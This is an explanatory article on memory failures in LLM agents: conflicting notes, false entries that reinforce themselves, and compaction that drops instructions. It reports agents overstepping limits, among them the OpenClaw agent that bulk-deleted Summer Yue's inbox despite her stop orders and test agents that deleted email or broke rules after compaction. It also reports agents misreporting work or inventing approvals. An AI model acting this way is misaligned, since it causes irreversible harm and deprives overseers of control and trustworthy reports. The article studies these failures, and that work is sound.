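How much memory helps depends on what the agent would do without it. An agent that would guess the customer's address benefits greatly from any notes. An agent that would ask for it saves only the time the question takes, so even a small risk of a wrong delivery could outweigh the benefit. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, users' preferences changed. After the change, an agent that kept every entry succeeded 14% of the time, while an agent with no memory succeeded 84% of the time. TEPA with an extra check on new entries reached 87%, but over the whole test it did no better than an agent with no memory.

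TEPA stores each entry under a key, such as "home city", with a value, such as "Leeds". When new evidence arrives under the same key, the software counts it as a confirmation (s) if the value matches and as a contradiction (f) if it differs. Its confidence in the entry is:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The software retires an entry when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule would react slowly to a change in a well-established fact, because an entry with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions to be retired. The software therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate drops below 34%, once there are at least three outcomes. A retired entry stays in an archive and can return if new evidence supports it.

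Counting makes sense when the agent has to infer a change from failures, but one statement may be enough when somebody states the new fact outright. Zhou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-v4-Flash on the numbered statements that Poikarayil and colleagues used. Keeping every entry gave 58% accuracy, while TEPA and simple replacement both gave 89%.

All these methods depend on recognising that two entries are about the same thing. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a language model to compare each new document with similar stored ones when the software adds it. This check found 84% of contradictions even when the new passage also contained five statements that were consistent with the store. A similar check made when answering found 86% when a passage made one claim, but only 52% when it made six. Software is therefore more likely to find contradictions if it looks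 for them when it saves an entry.

It can also retire entries that are still true. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly retired 34% of these in Zhao and colleagues' tests on stores with several facts about each subject. A shop's records also hold several facts about each customer, such as an address, an order history and a list of complaints.

Contradictions like the one between cycling and the broken leg are harder still, because the two entries would have different keys. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model that Chao and colleagues tested in spring 2026, answered 46% of the questions about such cases correctly. GPT-4o-mini answered 4% correctly on its own and 69% with CUPMem, a memory system the researchers built. When a new entry arrives, CUPMem also looks for entries on other subjects that it might affect, then marks each affected entry as current, stale or unknown.

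### When several agents divide the reading

Some operators split a large job between a lead agent and several workers, each with its own context, so two contradictory entries may never appear in the same context. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical contradictions in the documents for 11 legal review tasks, for example by changing a company's revenue in some files but not in others. The agents had to write a report on any warning signs. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under each arrangement, with about the same spending.

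| | Agents read both figures | Lead received both | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Delegation optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Delegation required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, workers read separate sets of documents and the lead couldn't read any. Together the workers found more of the contradictory pairs than a single agent did, but they reported both figures to the lead for only 35% of the pairs they had read. A revenue figure looks unremarkable to a worker who has seen only one version of it, so the worker may leave it out of the summary.

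Even when both conflicting figures reached the lead, the conflict often went unnoticed. The final report flagged 72% of conflicts when one worker had supplied both figures, but only 17% when the figures came from different workers. A worker that supplied both may already have spotted the conflict and pointed it out.

The fall in detection from 16.2% to 13.2% is less certain than the loss of evidence behind it. Detection fell by 5.5 percentage points for each GPT model but rose by 2.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The required arrangement also changed several things at once: it forced delegation, divided the documents and barred the lead agent from reading them. All three models did best when delegation was optional, although the two GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs.

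The single agent's results matter more for a shop with one agent. That agent read both figures in half the cases but flagged only about a third as many conflicts. This is consistent with Huq and colleagues' finding that a model's activations can reflect a conflict that its reply omits. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will report a contradiction because it has read both sides.

### Trusting the newest entry

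The simplest rule for a contradiction is to trust the newest entry. *FadeMem* (2026) describes a memory system that uses a version of this rule. When a new entry contradicts an old one, the software reduces the old entry's strength, with larger reductions for older entries. The tests by Poikarayil and colleagues cannot show whether the rule is sound, because in their data the newest statement is correct by definition.

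The shop's notes show where it fails. In each row below, the agent receives the same two notes, Leeds in March and York in June:

| What happened | Where the kettle should go in November | Result of trusting the newest entry |
|---|---|---|
| The customer moved in June | York | Right |
| The March note was a mistake | York | Right |
| The customer visited a sister in York in June | Leeds | Wrong |
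| The customer lives in York only in term time | York | Right, but wrong in the holidays |

No rule that uses only the text and dates of these notes can be right in every row. A better model can't solve this either, because the information that distinguishes the rows is missing from its context.

In MemConflict's static questions, the newest entry is deliberately false. A user first gives a true birthplace and later mentions a false one, and the six systems in *EMIR²* answered between 19% and 44% of such questions correctly. An operator could improve on this by listing facts that don't change and preventing later entries from overwriting them. But the earlier statement is always true in this test, so a system that trusted the oldest entry would get a perfect score, whereas real customers also correct earlier mistakes. When two entries give different birthplaces, one of them is wrong, and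 the dates don't show which.

Richer notes would settle some cases. If the June entry included the customer's own words, "I'm at my sister's in York this week", the agent could see that the address was temporary. Stating when a fact stops being valid also helps far more than giving only a date. In an experiment in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), models read evidence for a fact that later changed, and the researchers altered only the date for which the model had to answer. When the evidence stated when the fact stopped being valid, Llama-70B switched to the current answer in 47 of 50 cases, or in all 50 if the limit was in a table. With only a date, it switched in at most 7. "The customer lived in Leeds until June" would be a much safer note than "12 March: The customer lives in Leeds", but the software can write it only if it knows that the customer moved.

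Another option is to leave some contradictions unresolved. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes software that applies fixed rules, without a language model, and preserves disputed information. Compared with always keeping the latest entry, it reduced wrong overwrites by 68% on one test and 45% on another. Some of that reduction came from deciding fewer cases.

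### When only the customer can settle it

An agent that declines to choose between contradictory entries helps only if somebody later settles which is right. For a refund, the shop should check its payment ledger rather than ask the customer, who may not know what the finance team decided and has a stake in the answer. But if the entries disagree about a home address, and neither they nor a recent order shows which is right, only the customer can settle it.

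Whether the agent should ask when two notes differ depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a wrong delivery costs the shop £20, and asking a question costs £1 in delay and annoyance. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that York is wrong exceeds 5%. If the shop would lose a £200 parcel, the threshold would be 0.5%. If the notes differ only on which greeting to use, the agent could use the newer note.

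A customer's message can itself reintroduce an outdated fact by treating it as current. Chao and colleagues tested this with requests such as one for a maintenance plan for a bicycle that the user supposedly rode every day. Where the old and new statements concerned the same fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change in 92% of cases when asked directly, but rejected the outdated assumption in only 30%. Going along with the user isn't always wrong, though, because an old fact can become true again. Someone who stopped cycling because of a broken leg may start again once it heals. If the shop's customer mentions "my flat in Leeds" in November, the agent should neither insist on York nor silently switch to Leeds, but ask which address to send the kettle to.

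*MoM* (2026) tested a memory system that keeps conflicting reports until a later check settles which is right. Two reports placed the same object in different locations, and nothing indicated which was newer or more authoritative. A memory that kept only the last report could be right only by chance, and it left no record of the conflict. The *MoM* system stored both locations as contested and flagged the conflict every time someone asked before the check. After the check, it marked the confirmed location and gave the right answer in 97.9% of cases.

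A plain store that kept all the reports did nearly as well at first, and the model detected the conflict 96.4% of the time. It may have done so much better than the agents reviewing legal documents because the question was about the disputed object itself. But after the check, it gave the right location in only 57.1% of cases, because the store still held both old reports and the model had to choose between them again for every question. The shop's agent would face the same problem after asking about the kettle. Unless the software saves the customer's reply and stops using the note it contradicts, both cities will be in the context again for the next delivery.

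## How false entries get into memory and stay there

When the notes give both Leeds and York for the same fact, the agent can compare the two entries. If the only entry on a subject is false, nothing in the context conflicts with it, so nothing prompts the agent to ask about it. Such entries often begin when one model gives a wrong answer and another includes it in a summary of the conversation. The memory store keeps the summary but doesn't record that the claim came from a model, and later model calls treat the claim as evidence.

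### One false refund in three sessions

In the invented shop, nobody has recorded a decision on the kettle refund, but on 5 November the agent replies that the shop approved it two days earlier. The customer answers, "Great, thanks for approving it!"

A model then reads the conversation and writes the notes. AWS's default prompt tells this model to take facts only from the user's messages, which should keep the agent's inventions out of the store. It doesn't help here, because the customer has just repeated the invention. The model saves an approval, and the customer writes twice more:

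| Session | Notes about a decision | The agent's reply | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | None | "We approved your refund on 3 November" | The shop approved the kettle refund |
| 14 November | One false entry | "We approved it, so your bank may be slow" | The customer's bank is delaying the approved refund |
| 2 December | Two false entries that agree | "Yes, our records confirm the approval" | The customer asked again about the approved refund |

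After the first session, the notes contain an answer, so the context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, and telling the agent to abstain when the notes lack an answer no longer helps. The November replies were also stored with more certainty than the agent had expressed. Its guess that the bank "may be slow" was stored as a statement that the bank is delaying the payment.

By December two entries agree, but both come from the same guess, so the second doesn't confirm the first. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) sums up the problem as "repetition is not evidence". It describes a system that gives less weight to repeated observations when they depend on one another, looks for counterevidence, and then saves the claim, rejects it or passes it on for review. Trusting the newest entry would fail here because, even if a refusal dated 30 October reached the store, the false approval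 would still be more recent.

### A denial saved as fact

A software developer's personal agent did much the same in April 2026, as חן recounts in *Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact*. The developer asked about Claude Mythos, a real Anthropic model. The agent, which ran on a Claude Sonnet model, replied that Mythos was folklore. A summarising program turned this denial into three entries, each labelled "fact". Four days later, in a new session, the agent repeated the claim. When the developer challenged it, the agent listed the stored entries.

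The developer had planned for a local model to check claims first, but that model had stopped responding and the system kept running without it. The database had a column for each entry's source, but it always read "summary", which identifies the program that wrote the entry and not the unchecked answer it came from. A reader commenting on חן's post added that software often drops such labels anyway when it turns entries into plain text for the context.

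Linking each entry to the original conversation would make its origin easier to trace, but may not settle whether the entry is true to its source. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined entries whose cited passages were not enough to support them, and found support for nearly 60% of them by searching more of the earlier history. Some of the other problems came from combining facts that were plausible separately. For example, a shop's memory could merge "the customer asked for a refund" and "the shop refunds damaged goods" into "the shop refunded the customer". Models that checked entries before the system saved them did not consistently reject unsupported ones, and more detailed checks sometimes rejected valid entries.

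### HaluMem's separate scores

Neither one developer's database nor a count of wrong answers shows how common false entries are. A wrong answer may come from what the system saved, what it failed to update, or how the model used accurate notes. Chen and colleagues built HaluMem to score these steps separately.

They generated profiles and life events for 20 fictional people, then turned the events into conversations with an assistant. The medium set has about 30,000 exchanges, 14,948 annotated facts and 3,467 questions. The long set adds unrelated conversation, such as maths problems, until each person's history reaches about a million tokens. Human annotators reviewed 700 sessions from the medium set and judged 95.7% of the facts and questions correct.

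The conversations contain traps, in which the assistant mentions a false detail about the user and the user doesn't confirm it. A good memory system leaves these details out. In one error the test looks for, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks Linda and Joseph in reply, but the system saves the detail about Mark.

After each session, the test compares the system's saved entries with the annotated facts, checks whether the system has made the necessary updates, and asks questions about the user. GPT-4o writes the answers from the retrieved entries and also grades them. These were the results for five systems on the medium set:

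| System | Accuracy of saved entries | Unconfirmed details kept out | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 60% | 45% | 62% | 37% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 26% | 74% | 19% |
| Supermemory | 61% | 52% | 16% | 82% | 22% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47% | 52% | 22% |
| Memobase | 32% | 81% | 5% | 94% | 30% |

A sixth system, a variant of Mem0, had the most accurate entries, at 61.9%. The Mem0 figures predate the April 2026 redesign. Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS, the system that gave the most correct answers (67%).

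MemOS found 74% of the facts it should have saved, while no other system scored on this reached 44%. But it did so by saving about 72,000 entries. At 60% accuracy, at least 29,000 of these must have been wrong or only partly right. It also saved more than half of the assistant's unconfirmed details. Memobase kept most of those details out, but it found only 15% of the facts it should have saved.

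On the long set, Mem0's store went from partly filled to nearly empty, with its share of facts found falling from 43% to 3%. The share of questions it left unanswered rose from 28% to 55%, while hallucinated answers fell slightly, from 19% to 17%. Losing nearly all its notes therefore led Mem0 mainly to abstain more. The variant of Mem0 lost slightly more of its notes, but its hallucinated answers rose from 19% to 22%, so the pattern doesn't hold for every system.

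### Why a low rate of wrong updates is misleading

Every system got fewer than 2% of updates wrong. That percentage is out of all the updates a system should have made, and five of the six systems missed more than half of them. Chen and colleagues warn that the low rate doesn't show that the systems resist hallucination, because so few cases reach the update step.

Memobase made 5.2% of the required updates correctly and 0.55% wrongly, so about one in ten of the updates it actually made was wrong. The share was one in 15 for Supermemory and less than one in 100 for MemOS.

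The researchers attribute most missed updates to the extraction step, since a system that never saved the old fact has nothing to revise. If the system did save the old fact, a missed update leaves a stale entry, such as a customer's previous address, which does as much harm as an invented one.

### Cleaner notes and wrong answers

Newer systems have improved on parts of the HaluMem results. In *MemReader* (2026), Kang, Li and colleagues trained small models to decide whether to save a detail, search for more context, hold the detail back or ignore it. MemGuard, from Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, keeps different kinds of entry in separate stores. MOSAIC, from Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, compares each new fact with similar stored ones before saving it. On the medium set they scored as follows:

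| System | Accuracy of saved entries | Unconfirmed details kept out | Updates correct | Answers correct | Answers hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS, original test | 60% | 45% | 62% | 67% | 15% |
| MemReader-4B | 92% | 19% | 95% | 57% | 29% |
| MemGuard | 90% | not reported | 71% | 60% | 16% |
| MOSAIC | 72% | 70% | 56% | 73% | 10% |

MemReader's entries and updates were far better than MemOS's, but its answers were worse. The answering model may be part of the reason, because Kang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini where the original test used GPT-4o. However, MemGuard also used GPT-4.1-mini and hallucinated much less. Another possible cause is that MemReader saved 81% of the assistant's unconfirmed details. Those entries could still have passed the accuracy check if the grader accepted anything the user or the assistant had mentioned.

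MOSAIC gave the best answers in the table, but it used a newer model than the original systems, so the gain may not come from its check. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues planted 50 errors in guidelines on high blood pressure. MOSAIC detected 33 of them, while six existing systems each detected between one and seven. Most of the errors MOSAIC missed contradicted entries outside the small group it compared.

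*TRUSTMEM* (2026) describes a system that still missed 49% of updates after being trained with a verifier for each change to memory. In *DeltaMem* (2026), the untrained versions of the system hallucinated in 22% to 24% of answers.

Perfect memory entries wouldn't remove every error either. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B HaluMem's own correct entries for eight people from the long set. The model answered 64% of the questions correctly, including 77% of those about details the user had never mentioned. With only five retrieved entries, it got 89% of the questions about unmentioned details right but did much worse overall. This fits Thakur and colleagues' finding that models abstain less when they receive more related text.

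### Which step to blame

Ha and colleagues worked backwards from wrong answers to their source. They sampled 300 errors that existing systems had made on LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled the errors, and human reviewers agreed with 93% of its detailed labels.

Some of the questions had no answer in the conversation, so the system should have abstained. Ha and colleagues traced 97.7% of the errors on these questions to the writing step. When a question did have an answer, they traced 63.8% of the errors to retrieval. Based on these figures, improving only retrieval would not fix most of the unsupported answers.

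But the order of the checks inflates the share of inventions attributed to the writing step. For a question without an answer, GPT-5.2 first looked for any stored entry that could have prompted the invention, even one "only loosely related" to it. If it found one, it attributed the invention to the writing step and did not check retrieval or the answering model. Suppose the shop's memory store contains the true note "28 October: The customer asked for a refund on the kettle", and the agent invents an approval. GPT-5.2 could trace the invention to that note and attribute it to the writing step, even though the answering model made the mistake.

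The retrieval category is also broad, including cases where the right entry reached the context but ranked below a misleading one. Another researcher might attribute those failures to the answering model. The analysis is good evidence that stored entries often contribute to unsupported answers, but weaker evidence that 97.7% of those entries were false.

### Separate stores for facts, events and rules

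Ha and colleagues argue that many errors arise because systems mix entries that serve different purposes. Their example is three notes about ibuprofen. The first is a fact, that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. The second is an event, that a friend took it for a headache and felt better. The third is a rule, that common painkillers are recommended for headaches. A system that stores all three together may turn the friend's experience into a general claim that ibuprofen works, or retrieve the event and the rule but not the asthma warning.

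MemGuard has a model divide each conversation into small entries and label each one a fact, an event or a rule. The model then rereads the conversation once to find anything it missed. Each type has its own store, so an event can't overwrite a fact. The model compares each new entry with up to 20 similar entries in the store for its type, then adds it, updates an old entry or skips it. A separate graph records links between entries in different stores.

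When a question arrives, a model estimates how useful each store is likely to be, and the software divides the retrieval budget in proportion. With a budget of 20 entries and weights of 60% for events, 30% for facts and 10% for rules, the software retrieves 12 events, six facts and two rules. It then follows links to related entries, ranks the results by similarity to the question, and lowers the score of any entry more than one link away.

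In the shop, "The customer visited a sister in York" would go into the event store, and "The customer lives in Leeds" into the fact store. A search for a home address would favour Leeds. The separation doesn't help if the model misreads the visit as a move, because "The customer lives in York" would then go into the fact store. The false refund approval would also be stored, correctly labelled as an event.

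On PerLTQA, another set of questions about personal histories, dividing a shared store by type lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%, presumably because related evidence ended up in different places. Choosing stores to suit the question raised accuracy to 74.2%, and adding the links raised it to 79.4%. Writing ten entries took about 18 seconds, compared with a fifth of a second for MemOS.

Ha and colleagues report that MemGuard scored 89.53% on HaluMem for "anti-hallucination accuracy", which measures the accuracy of saved entries, not of answers. 16.3% of MemGuard's answers were still hallucinations. The comparison with older systems also mixes different models and graders. When Ha and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data, entry accuracy was 74.5%. That is still well above the earlier best of 61.9%, but the drop suggests that more than half of the apparent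 gain came from the change of models.

### Lessons an agent writes about its own failures

Some agents also write notes about their own work. In a design called Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a short diagnosis, and the software adds this reflection to the context for the next attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reanalysed old logs of GPT-3.5 working this way in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The simulator restated the task before every attempt, but its feedback didn't explain why an attempt had failed.

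To find agents that had stopped learning, the researchers calculated a repetition rate for each task:

repetition rate = later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one ÷ all reflections after the first

Two reflections counted as near copies if a standard text comparison rated them at least 85% similar. Of the 50 tasks that needed any reflections, 16 had a repetition rate of at least half. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the right object. In one task the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

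Dixit and colleagues then used a simple program, instead of the model, to identify what had gone wrong. It searched the log for repeated actions and actions that had no effect, and listed them in the prompt. In new runs, 86% of the reflections named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name exact objects, so copying from the prompt may explain much of the rise in correct object names.

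Better reflections rarely led to success. With the parsed failures, the agent completed three of the 16 tasks within ten attempts. When the researchers wiped its memory before every attempt, it completed two. It completed both on the first attempt, but had needed seven and eight attempts in the original runs, so the old reflections may well have held it back on those tasks. It failed the other 14 even without memory, which suggests that false reflections weren't the main obstacle.

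The original results are hard to interpret because the paper's comparison says the agent finished all 16 tasks in the original runs, taking between two and 14 attempts, but its summary counts none as solved. If the agent finished tasks whose objects its reflections never named, it must sometimes have ignored its notes. A mismatch between the old logs and the task names would also produce a count of zero, and the published figures can't rule this out.

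This particular failure may also be limited to an older model. GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, but it kept repeating unhelpful advice, with a repetition rate of 0.53, and completed only two tasks.

More informative feedback may help. In programming tasks, where tests identify the check that failed, only 4 of 23 problems had repetitive reflections. The figure was 55 of 67 in a simulated online shop that reported only success or failure. The tasks differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. The agent in the invented shop example gets even less information, because nobody tells it that the refund it announced never existed.

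Chance can also produce a false lesson. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model writes a lasting lesson from an outcome that the researchers assigned at random. Something similar could happen if the shop later approved a refund that its agent had invented. The agent might record that promising approval early works well, and promise it early to other customers too.

An agent may follow a false lesson in its memory even when it can work out the right answer. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory contained a false link between the word "Tuesday" and doubling a number. The agent recognised that the answer to a problem was 61, but doubled it anyway and gave 122.

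### When an agent keeps reading its own answers

In the shop, one invented approval led to further entries that supported it. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from HaluMem's, tested how far this process can go. They filled a store with ten records of a figure for an invented company, nine of them with the same wrong digit. At each step the software picked eight records at random, a model answered a plain question about the figure, and the software saved the answer as a new record. The software repeated this 150 times without deleting any records.

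Suppose the store has n records, a share f of them false, and the model gives a false answer with probability γ. One more answer changes the false share, on average, by:

(γ − f) ÷ (n + 1)

The false share therefore tends to grow when the model is wrong more often than the records are. But the model's error rate, γ, rises as more of the eight records contain the false figure, so each false answer makes later false answers more likely and each true answer makes them less likely.

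As a result, few stores ended with an even mix of true and false entries. In 220 runs with five open models, 173 stores ended mostly false, 39 mostly true and only eight in between. A model that ignored the records and guessed at a fixed rate would have produced many more mixed stores. Larger models did no better in a further test, where 85% of their stores ended mostly false, including all 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

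The first few answers mattered most. The researchers made a fixed number of the new records true, as if somebody had checked them. Without checks, 47% of the stores in this comparison ended mostly false. Checks at the end of the run reduced this to 40%, checks spread evenly to 33%, and checks at the start to 20%. A true record added early has more effect because the store might hold ten records rather than 150, and it also influences every later answer.

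A rule that accepted only answers agreeing with the majority of records made things worse, because it rejected corrections and left an average of 99.3% of the records false. Labelling records by source had no effect unless the label was related to whether they were true. For a shop, marking an entry "written by a model" would help only if such entries are less reliable and the answering model uses the label.

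These percentages don't apply directly to a real shop. Customers rarely ask the same question 150 times, and most memory systems retrieve entries by similarity, not at random. When the researchers switched to retrieval by similarity, the share of memory stores that ended up mostly false fell by 50 percentage points when one record in ten was false at the start, but rose by 7 points when nine in ten were. Knowledge from training also offers some protection. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the error 71% of the time for the real facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. The shop's agent would have no such protection for a customer's refund, because the refund wouldn't be in its training data.

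False entries can also persist when an agent saves a single summary instead of separate records. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for false claims that survive as a model repeatedly rewrites its own memory. If the shop's agent kept one paragraph about each customer, every rewrite could repeat the approved refund, and the November conversation that produced it might no longer appear anywhere.

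The experiment's models also had an advantage over the shop's agent, because every memory store began with at least one true record that a model could retrieve and repeat. The shop agent's memory has no true entry about the refund decision, so further conversations with the agent can't correct the false approval unless somebody brings in outside information, such as the payment ledger.

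## When the missing memory is an instruction and the agent acts

Suppose the shop recalls a kettle. Its manager tells the agent to work out and pay 120 refunds, but to send no money until she has checked the list. The job takes hours, and partway through, the software replaces the early conversation with a summary that covers the customers and the amounts but not the instruction to wait. The agent has told nobody anything false, but it then pays all 120 customers before the manager has checked the list.

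### How compaction works

Compaction, the replacement of a long history with a summary, usually follows the steps that Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues set out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026):

1. After each reply, the software counts the tokens the session has used and compares the total with a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. When the total reaches the threshold, the software asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise its progress.
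3. The software opens a fresh context containing the operator's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.
4. The agent carries on from this new context.

Some products also keep the latest messages word for word. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information discarded by compaction does not reach the model in later steps. An agent can reread a file it has saved, but an instruction typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else.

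*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that summarizing contexts of 100,000 tokens shrank them by a factor of 182 on average. Summaries of 10,000-token contexts were about the same length, so the longer contexts had to fit ten times as much material, including any rules, into the same space. On one set of agent logs, at best about 90% of the rules survived from the shorter contexts and 36% from the longer ones.

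A summary can also change an instruction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a coding agent that had finished editing one file and was supposed to leave another untouched. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove a function "from everywhere". The agent followed it, and the program broke.

### Why a missing rule leaves no blank

A customer's question about a refund gives the model something specific to look for, so it can detect that the notes don't contain it. After compaction, when a summary replaces the agent's earlier context, the next message may only be "continue", which doesn't prompt the agent to check whether it is allowed to make a payment. If the summary left out a prohibition, the context looks the same as if nobody had ever given it.

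Telling the agent to abstain when information is missing doesn't help here, because nothing appears to be missing. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes compaction as partly a problem of self-knowledge, because the agent has to work out what it had intended, which claims it had established and what information it no longer has. Identifying the lost information is especially hard when the summary doesn't list what it left out.

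Saving the full history to a file lets an agent recover what it has lost, but the agent needs a reason to open the file. Salle and colleagues tested this with the file's location included in the summary and found that agents did their tasks no better.

### Whether acting on a bad summary is hallucination

An action can be a hallucination if it implies something false or unsupported. For example, paying a refund implies that the manager wants it paid now. Whether the context supports that depends on what the summary contains.

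Suppose the summary reads "Pay the 120 refunds", which is true but leaves out half of the manager's instruction. The agent then makes a mistake by following the summary faithfully, and no model has hallucinated. If the manager asked only for a list of refunds and the summarising model turned this into an order to pay them, that model hallucinated an instruction. If the summary correctly recorded the request for a list and the agent paid anyway, the agent supplied the permission itself.

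Three failures therefore need separate names, because different evidence exposes them:

| Failure | Example in the shop | Is it a hallucination? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost prohibition | The summary omits "wait until I've checked the list" | No | The manager's original message |
| Invented permission | A note reads "The manager approved the list", but she hasn't seen it | Yes, by the model that wrote the note | The absence of any such message from her |
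| Invented record of work | A note reads "All 120 refunds paid", but the payment program stopped at 40 | Yes, by the model that wrote the note | The payment ledger |

An agent that later acts on either false note is following its memory correctly, but the memory is wrong. The failures can also combine. If a rule to wait for approval survives compaction alongside an invented approval, the rule gives no protection.

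### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". But it began deleting messages in bulk, and she ran to the computer to stop it. Willison (2026) reproduced her post and described her screenshots.

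| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agent ran bulk deletion commands while Yue told it to stop | Her screenshots |
| She had told it to wait for approval | Her account |
| The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox | Her account |
| Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction | Her account |
| Compaction removed the instruction to wait, and the deletions followed from that | Her inference |

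It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it deleted the entire inbox. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* notes that the outlet could not independently verify what happened.

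Yue's explanation is plausible, and one detail in the screenshots fits it. The agent wrote a comment in its commands proposing to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for messages on its "keep list". A summary that preserved the sorting but lost the rule could lead to a command like that, although the agent may have made the list after compaction.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going when she objected. Her screenshots show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that. By her account, the original instruction was already gone, but these messages were new. According to readers' comments reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw has a built-in command that responds to a plain "stop", so her longer messages may not have triggered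 it. They may also not have reached the model while it was running a chain of commands.

Before the incident, Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. But she told a user on X that she might have missed something, and that this was "the part I haven't figured out yet". A leftover instruction could have led the agent to act even if the order to wait was still in its context. Confirming the cause would require the summary and the model's full input.

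The agent's apology doesn't show whether it still remembered her order to wait when it acted. It acknowledged that it had violated her instructions, but her question about what happened mentioned the order, so it could have learned of the order from that. It also told her that it had saved the rule to its memory and that "It won't happen again". Tom's Hardware notes that the contents of this memory file survive compaction, but the promise holds only if the software loads the file each time and the model obeys the rule.

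### The same failure in experiments

Wang and colleagues built a test modelled on Yue's report. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model, a simulated inbox of 460 emails, too large for the 100,000-token limit they had set. They asked it to suggest deletions and not to act until told. In 20 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. The researchers then resumed each session five times from the same summary, with a different message each time, such as "Keep going". None of the messages authorised a deletion, but the agent deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations.

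The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 of the 100 continuations, and the agent deleted email in two of those (8%). In the 75 where the instruction was missing, it deleted email in 28 (37%). This shows that an agent can fail in the way Yue described, but not that hers did. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because the 100 continuations came from only 20 summaries.

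Losing the instruction was only part of the problem, because the agent still deleted email in 13 continuations when the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. In one, the agent wrote its own statement resembling an approval and deleted a message. In another, it asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same step, and it eventually deleted eight messages.

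*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the missing rule causes the violation. In one of its nine tasks, a company rule bars email to outsiders, and after routine work somebody asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. In 189 trials, seven models never broke a rule that was still in their context. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. Chen then gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule 60% of the time. Putting the rule back into the same summary cut this to zero.

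The increase in violations depended on what kind of rule the summary left out. For five ordinary company rules, such as a spending limit, violations rose from 0% to 50%. For four general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, they rose by only 6 percentage points, because models often refuse such requests even without a rule. Training does not give models a similar tendency to refuse requests that break an instruction like the shop manager's.

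The model that writes the summary matters more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the company rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, however. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the violation rate across the models fell from 28% to 7%.

In ordinary use, summaries seem to preserve more. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of the 269 instructions users gave before a compaction survived it. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without a prohibition, though not necessarily correctly.

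An operator could easily miss the loss, because tests of finished work don't measure it. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary had lost about one rule and the thirtieth had lost 2.65, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Compacting much earlier barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Some agents cheated, but the lost rules don't explain why, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

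### A decision that nobody made

Philip Ward runs a group of agents at work that share a store of documents. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (2026), he describes reading one agent's reasoning as it worked and seeing a line close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. The agent couldn't tell him where the line came from. He concluded that an earlier agent had written the supposed decision into a document. Once he explained what he wanted, the current agent corrected the document.

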